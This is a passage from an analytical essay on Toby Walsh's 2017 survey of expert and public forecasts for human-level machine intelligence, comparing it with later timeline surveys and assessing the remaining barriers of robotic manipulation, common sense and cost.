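### Whether the samples represent experts and the public

The non-experts read an article about AI and then followed a link to a survey about jobs. People who find AI impressive are probably more likely than others to do this, so the group may have given earlier dates than the wider public would.

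But a survey of the US public found an even earlier date. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 US adults how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it more demandingly than Walsh did, as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, and the combined forecast reaches 50% in 2026. Even the 195 respondents with a computing or engineering degree gave a median of 50% by 2028. The gap Walsh found between experts and non-experts is therefore probably not due to which people chose to take his survey.

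The year 2026 itself deserves little weight. It is earlier than any date the respondents were asked about, so it depends on the curves that Zhang and Dafoe fitted to the answers. Some people may also have answered "50%" for the first date because they had no idea, and then felt they had to give higher numbers for the later dates.

Some of Walsh's experts might have been out of touch, because they qualified through papers from 2011, more than five years before the survey and a year before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition. However, the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* included only people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and its median for HLMI was 2057. That is only four and eight years earlier than Walsh's 2061 and 2065, so old publications probably didn't distort his result much.

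Walsh's own defence is that the best-known earlier survey had a worse sample. Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies in 2012 and 2013, and 72 of them came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. Walsh suspected that researchers who try to build general intelligence would expect it soon. The medians for a 50% chance of HLMI bear him out:

| Group | Replies | 50% year |
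|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on general AI | 72 | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 2040 |

But this explains only part of the difference between the two surveys, because the most-cited authors' date is still 11 years earlier than the date Walsh's AI experts gave. For a 90% chance, the most-cited authors gave 2070, slightly earlier than the whole sample's 2075.

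Müller and Bostrom's overall median dates for a 10% and a 50% chance, 2022 and 2040, are also close to those of Walsh's *non-experts*, 2026 and 2039. If Walsh had used Müller and Bostrom's respondents as his experts, he would have found almost no gap between experts and non-experts at 50%.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had similar doubts about Müller and Bostrom's sample. In March 2016 he polled 193 fellows of the AAAI about superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Superintelligence is a far higher standard than HLMI, and "more than 25 years" covers any date after 2041, so the poll fits an HLMI date of 2040 about as well as one of 2061.

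### Whether AI researchers can date HLMI

Researchers know how current systems work and where they fail, but this may not help much in predicting the next forty years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long-term study in which political experts forecast worse than crude statistical extrapolations. But it also argues that technical progress is often surprisingly regular, and that combining many people's forecasts usually gives a better prediction than one chosen at random.

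If researchers had a firm basis for their dates, one would expect surveys to agree when they ask about the same thing and to differ when they don't. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported a survey from 2019, and Katja Grace, who had led the 2016 survey, repeated it with colleagues in 2022 and 2023. Together with Walsh's survey, these give the following dates:

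| Year | Respondents | HLMI arrives when machines can do... | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2017 (Walsh) | 301 | most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| 2019 | 289 | over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | same as 2016 | about 2060 |
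| 2023 | 2,778 | same as 2016 | 2047 |

(The 2016 date is 2057, 2058 or 2061 depending on how one combines the individual answers.)

The first four rows agree more closely than they should. Walsh's definition is much easier to satisfy than the one from 2016, so his experts should have given an earlier date. Perhaps they were more pessimistic than the machine learning researchers, or perhaps many respondents were thinking of "human-level AI" in general and paid little attention to the definition.

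The date in the 2023 survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two. The new date is closer to the 2039 of Walsh's non-experts than to the 2061 of his AI experts, even though it is for a more demanding milestone. This weakens the case for using the experts' 2017 dates to correct the non-experts, though it doesn't show that the non-experts were right.

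Wording can move the answers much further than that. In 2016, some respondents answered a question about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, instead of one about HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 50% date was 45 years away for HLMI and 122 years away for full automation. In 2023 the two dates were 2047 and 2116. Respondents may picture what software can do when they think about tasks, but picture replacing a nurse or a judge when they think about occupations.

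That 77-year difference is about three times the gap between Walsh's experts and non-experts. He asked both groups the same question, so wording alone can't explain why they disagreed. But the effect of wording makes it hard to say how many decades the experts thought were left.

The researchers disagreed widely. In 2016, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who took it in North America expected it in 74. Neither citations nor seniority predicted a researcher's date.

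### How the experts' shorter forecasts have fared

The 2016 respondents also gave dates for specific milestones, some of which can now be checked. They gave even odds that AI would translate about as well as an amateur by 2024 and write high-school essays by 2026. Language models could do both by about 2023. The forecasts for truck driving (2027), retail work (2031) and surgery (2053) are still open.

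Zhang and colleagues put the 2016 forecast for an AI-written bestseller at 2059. A new group of researchers, surveyed three years later, gave 2034. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted 49 people from the 2016 survey, whose date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this shift could be chance, but the researchers' optimism about particular tasks clearly hadn't brought their date for HLMI forward.

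AI's progress in mathematics also surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that domain experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given it a 2.3% chance. The experts were closer, which is a point in favour of expertise, but both groups thought the result unlikely.

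Walsh's non-experts can't be scored in the same way. Their median year for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2026, and on the usual reading of the definition HLMI has not arrived, since robots still can't do most manual jobs outside limited settings. But a person who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 also gave a 90% chance that it would not, so its absence doesn't prove them wrong. Its arrival wouldn't have proved them wrong either, because things with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Testing such forecasts requires many of them, and about one in ten should come true.

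A single outcome can still provide a little evidence. Suppose the experts gave HLMI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and the non-experts gave it 10%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the experts gave a 95% chance to the actual outcome and the non-experts gave it 90%. That barely favours the experts, by a factor of 95/90, or about 1.06.

### The three barriers in 2026

Walsh named manipulation, common-sense reasoning and natural language understanding as remaining challenges for AI and robotics. Language understanding is no longer a general obstacle to automating office work, since language models now write reports, translate and follow long instructions. The remaining problems have more to do with reliability than with understanding text.

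Common sense is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the model is reading about a situation or acting in it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios. When the scenarios were text, the models nearly always behaved sensibly. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary use. Some of the failures may also come from poor perception instead of poor reasoning, though a household robot would need to be good at both.

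Manipulation is still the strongest of the three barriers, although it too has weakened. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They can do much of the work in driving and warehouse jobs but little of the work in nursing or general repair.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%, in about 2066. Better AI or mass production could change the price trend, but forecasts of general-purpose robots have a long record of being too early. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

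Walsh's caution has therefore held up much better for physical work than for office work. His experts and non-experts disagreed most about economists, engineers, lawyers and technical writers, who mainly do office work.

### Whether the public is still ahead of the experts

In newer surveys the public no longer always expects more from AI, or expects it sooner, than the experts do:

| Survey | Question | Experts | Public |
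|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | Will AI lead to fewer jobs within 20 years? | 39% yes | 64% yes |
| | Fewer jobs for teachers? | 31% yes | 43% yes |
| | Fewer jobs for lawyers? | 38% yes | 23% yes |
| | Fewer jobs for truck drivers? | 62% yes | 33% yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success? | 2030 | 2037 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% yes | 39% yes |

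Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences. Of the three surveys, it is the closest to Walsh's comparison, and its overall result is in the same direction as his. The results for individual occupations are more mixed. Walsh's non-experts were about 20 percentage points more likely than his experts to mark lawyers as at risk, whereas Pew's experts were 15 points more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for lawyers. For doctors, the public was more pessimistic in both surveys. Pew asked about the number of jobs and Walsh asked about automation, so a change of opinion is only one possible explanation for the difference on lawyers.

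The software forecasts come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts also gave a median of 2050 for AGI, and the superforecasters gave 2047, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition requires more skill than Walsh's but excludes manual work.

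These dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast, but it is fairer to compare Walsh's 2061 with 2057 than with 2050.

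*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gap, between Anthropic's staff and US adults. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of what they now do at work. Only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. But these experts are very different from the conference authors Walsh surveyed. They work for a company that builds AI, use it every day, and may have joined because they expected rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most forecasts from the panel mentioned above fell far short of AI lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

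The public sample has limits too. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains that the 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people choose to join. The analysis also leaves out "don't know" answers, which made up 12% to 21% of responses, depending on the question.

Experts now seem to expect faster progress on near-term abilities than the public does. The forecasting panel gave the same result, so this doesn't depend only on Anthropic's staff. Experts may know more about how quickly current systems are improving. None of these surveys compares experts' and the public's dates for HLMI, so the gap Walsh measured could have closed, reversed or persisted. Repeating his eighth question with similar groups would show which of these happened.

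### How much time a later date would give

Even if the experts of 2017 were right about HLMI, society has less extra time than the 22 to 26 years between the experts' and non-experts' 50% dates suggest. A government that wants to be ready for a one-in-ten chance of HLMI should look at the 10% dates, which were only seven to nine years apart.

Many people could also lose their jobs long before machines can do most professions. Walsh's experts marked more than 40% of the 70 occupations as at risk by 2037, which he acknowledges is a large fraction. They expected fewer occupations to be at risk by then than the non-experts did, but their count doesn't show how much later the others would follow.

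The price of robots is a better reason to expect more time, at least for manual workers. Neither group's HLMI date reflects that price, because Walsh's definition of HLMI ignores cost.

Walsh also hoped that lowering public expectations would help avoid another AI "winter," like those in the past when disappointing progress led research funding to collapse. Expecting too much does carry that risk, but expecting too little can also do harm. A country that prepares for 2039 may spend money on retraining and income support earlier than necessary if HLMI arrives in 2062, though much of that spending would be useful anyway. But if it prepares for 2062 and HLMI arrives in 2039, mid-career workers may have to find new work before that support exists.
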